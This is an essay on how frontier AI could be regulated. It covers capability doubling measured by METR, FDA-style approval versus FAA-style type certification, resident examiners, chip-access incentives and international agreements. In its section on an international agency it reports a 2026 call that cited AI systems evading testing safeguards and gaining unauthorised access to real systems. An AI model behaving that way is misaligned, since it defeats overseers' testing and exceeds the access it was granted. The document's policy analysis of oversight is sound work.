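METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Its measure, the time horizon, is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds half the time, and it covers mostly software work. During a two-year review, the number of doublings would be:

24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.7, or about a hundredfold increase

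The longest time horizon METR reported was 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would take it to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The comparison with older regimes is discouraging, even though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long and danger does not rise in exact proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do.

| Revision | Time taken | Doublings at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
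| NIH rules on gene drives, from proposal to adoption | 8 months | 2 |
| Basel Committee's latest G-SIB amendments, from proposal to final text | 2 years 7 months | 9 |
| CDC's select agent list, from first request for comments to final rule | 4 years 9 months | 16 |
| DO-178C, the aircraft software standard | 7 years | 23 |
| US biosafety manual, from fifth to sixth edition | 11 years | 37 |

A threshold defined by a particular capability can remain valid even as more models reach it, but the tests and safeguards attached to it go out of date as models improve. A test built around hour-long tasks reveals little about a model that can work for a month, and a barrier that contained last year's model may not contain the next one.

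Legislators could put the duty to test in the law and let the regulator update the tests, much as the European Commission can amend the technical annexes on driving tests. Reviews could also follow progress in AI rather than a fixed schedule. If a review were required after every two doublings, there would currently be one about every seven months, close to the fastest revision in the table. The regulator would need permanent staff, because a committee that meets every few years could not keep up.

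### What could persuade states and companies to accept inspection

States without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards partly in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Governments adopt the Basel rules partly because banks from countries with recognised rules get better treatment abroad. Belfield thinks access to advanced chips could be a similar incentive for states to regulate AI. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import the chips only if an international agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. Within each country, only developers that accepted oversight could accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

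This works as long as most countries depend on a few suppliers. It gives no leverage over a state that makes its own advanced chips, or over a supplier that does not want to be inspected itself.

Access to the best models is another possible reward. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that users in the Netherlands and the rest of Europe had abruptly lost access, and that Europe had no say in the decision and no right of appeal. The episode showed that the threat of losing access can be powerful. But governments may be unwilling to accept intrusive inspections in return for access that one country can withdraw overnight, so an agreement would have to guarantee access to states that comply.

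Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug manufacturers earn more from new products than from old ones, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge their next application. Frontier AI developers also depend on a stream of new products, so they would have a similar incentive. Competition between countries doesn't always weaken standards. Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States but moved towards the American approach.

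### The case against a simple approval regime

Many proposals for licensing AI take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's method *approval regulation*. The regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. The regulator can insist on good tests because it has the power to refuse.

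Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works for drugs under conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet:

- **A stable product.** A drug is an identifiable molecule, so evidence from thousands of patients concerns the same thing. Users can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product.
- **Little danger before approval.** A failed drug sits on a shelf. Someone can steal an unreleased model, or its developer can use it internally.
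- **Visible development.** A company can hardly run a large clinical trial in secret, because hospitals, funders and outside scientists take part. An AI developer can train and test a model with only its own staff.
- **Known companies.** Regulators know the main drug manufacturers. Many organisations may adapt or deploy an AI model, often with less expertise than its original developer and no access to its records.

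Even the FDA struggles to enforce some duties. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

Carpenter and Ezell consider two obstacles to approval regulation for AI the most serious. Regulators may be unable to enforce rigorous testing and restrictions on development, and AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they do not think approval regulation is impossible. Under its original law of 1906, the FDA had no power to block most new drugs. It gained that power in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and a 1962 law required drug makers to prove effectiveness. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could provide the experience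 needed for stricter ones. They acknowledge that the worst AI accidents may be hard to recover from, so governments might not get to learn from one before adopting stricter rules.

### Type certification for AI

*Certified Safe* takes up these doubts and designs a regime around them, based mainly on the FAA's type certificate. It would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator would have to give permission at several points:

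1. The developer reports how much compute it plans to use.
2. Before training, it applies for authorisation. It describes the model, predicts the model's abilities at intervals during training, and shows that its safety measures and data centres are adequate.
3. During training, the regulator compares the model's actual abilities with the predictions. If a model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through and was still improving fast, the regulator could halt the run. Meanwhile, the two sides negotiate a certification basis, as they would for an aircraft.
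4. After training, the developer carries out the agreed tests and the regulator checks the results.
5. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that says where and how the developer may deploy it. Inspections and incident reports continue afterwards.

Predicting an AI model's abilities in advance is a useful addition to the aviation approach because it gives the regulator something to check before the model is finished. Developers also have a reason to predict accurately, since they may face a pause if they predict too little and must pay for unnecessary security if they predict too much.

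The proposal grades 12 challenges it faces and classes five as "deep", meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without much more work on them. Carpenter and Ezell had already raised doubts about three of these: listing every necessary requirement, proving that a model meets each one, and stopping developers from secretly using unapproved models. The other two are the declining usefulness of a fixed compute threshold and the risk of slowing American companies down.

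The proposal grades secret training as a "shallow" challenge, which now looks too optimistic. One reason it gave was that large US data centres already had to report to the federal government, but the 2023 executive order that required this has since been revoked. Its favourable account of aviation safety also needs qualifying, because its figure of only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010 leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad.

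### Procedures that could work without the old numbers

A negotiated certification basis would suit AI because it does not require legislators to foresee every model. The basis for the Airbus A380 included 32 special conditions. An AI regulator could, for example, add a condition when a model gained the ability to act on the internet, without changing the rules for everyone. The main danger, as the MCAS failure shows, is that a regulator that knows much less than the company may agree to conditions that leave out the most important feature.

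Examiners assigned full-time to one company, like the NRC's resident inspectors, could narrow that gap. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank groups. Twenty examiners at each of ten AI developers would total 200, whereas US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. The AI examiners would need access to internal models, test records and staff throughout development, but not necessarily an office at the company, since British bank supervisors generally work without one.

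Inspectors who spend years with a company can come to see things its way, and some will hope for a job there. Rotating them, as the NRC does, reduces this risk but loses some of their knowledge of the company. Supervisors also need to act promptly on what they find, and those overseeing Silicon Valley Bank were too slow to do so.

Aviation grades scrutiny by the worst effect a failure could have, which is harder to apply to frontier AI. An aircraft display has a defined function, but the worst thing a general-purpose model could help someone do may always be catastrophic, which would put every frontier model in the top grade. Regulators could instead grade each system by what it is allowed to do. A model that drafts letters for a person to check would need less independent testing than the same model with control of a power grid. This would address accidents in use but would not limit theft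 or deliberate misuse of the model itself.

A regulator could tailor its inspection plan to each AI developer, as the IAEA does for each state. A company that gave examiners full access to its chip records and internal models might get fewer routine visits, while one that refused would get more. To avoid the suspicion of favouritism that the IAEA faced, the regulator would need to publish the factors it uses and let an independent reviewer compare the plans.

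### An international agency for AI

In September 2026, leaders of many countries issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office. They asked for something stronger than national rules, referring to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but did not specify those thresholds.

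Twenty-one countries and the European Commission had signed by September 22, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. An agency without the United States and China would have no right to inspect most of the leading developers.

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely, because verifying compliance with a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users and how easily people can build AI into other systems. But the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can restrict frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Kozyulin's objections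 are convincing for finished models, which anyone can copy, but weaker for the largest training runs, where inspectors can count the chips.

Britain, France and Japan joined a later and more detailed agreement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Nine governments and nine companies signed it on November 9. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Google or Meta. The companies that signed committed to mechanisms that can shut down models during training, during internal use and after release. All the signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format.

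Such a framework could eventually support peer review of AI regulators, similar to the Basel Committee's assessments of banking rules. Reviewers would first need an agreed text to grade regulators against, and the declaration so far contains mostly general promises. Unlike the Basel assessors, they would also have to examine how well each regulator does its job, because a country could adopt every agreed rule and still have no one able to test a model.
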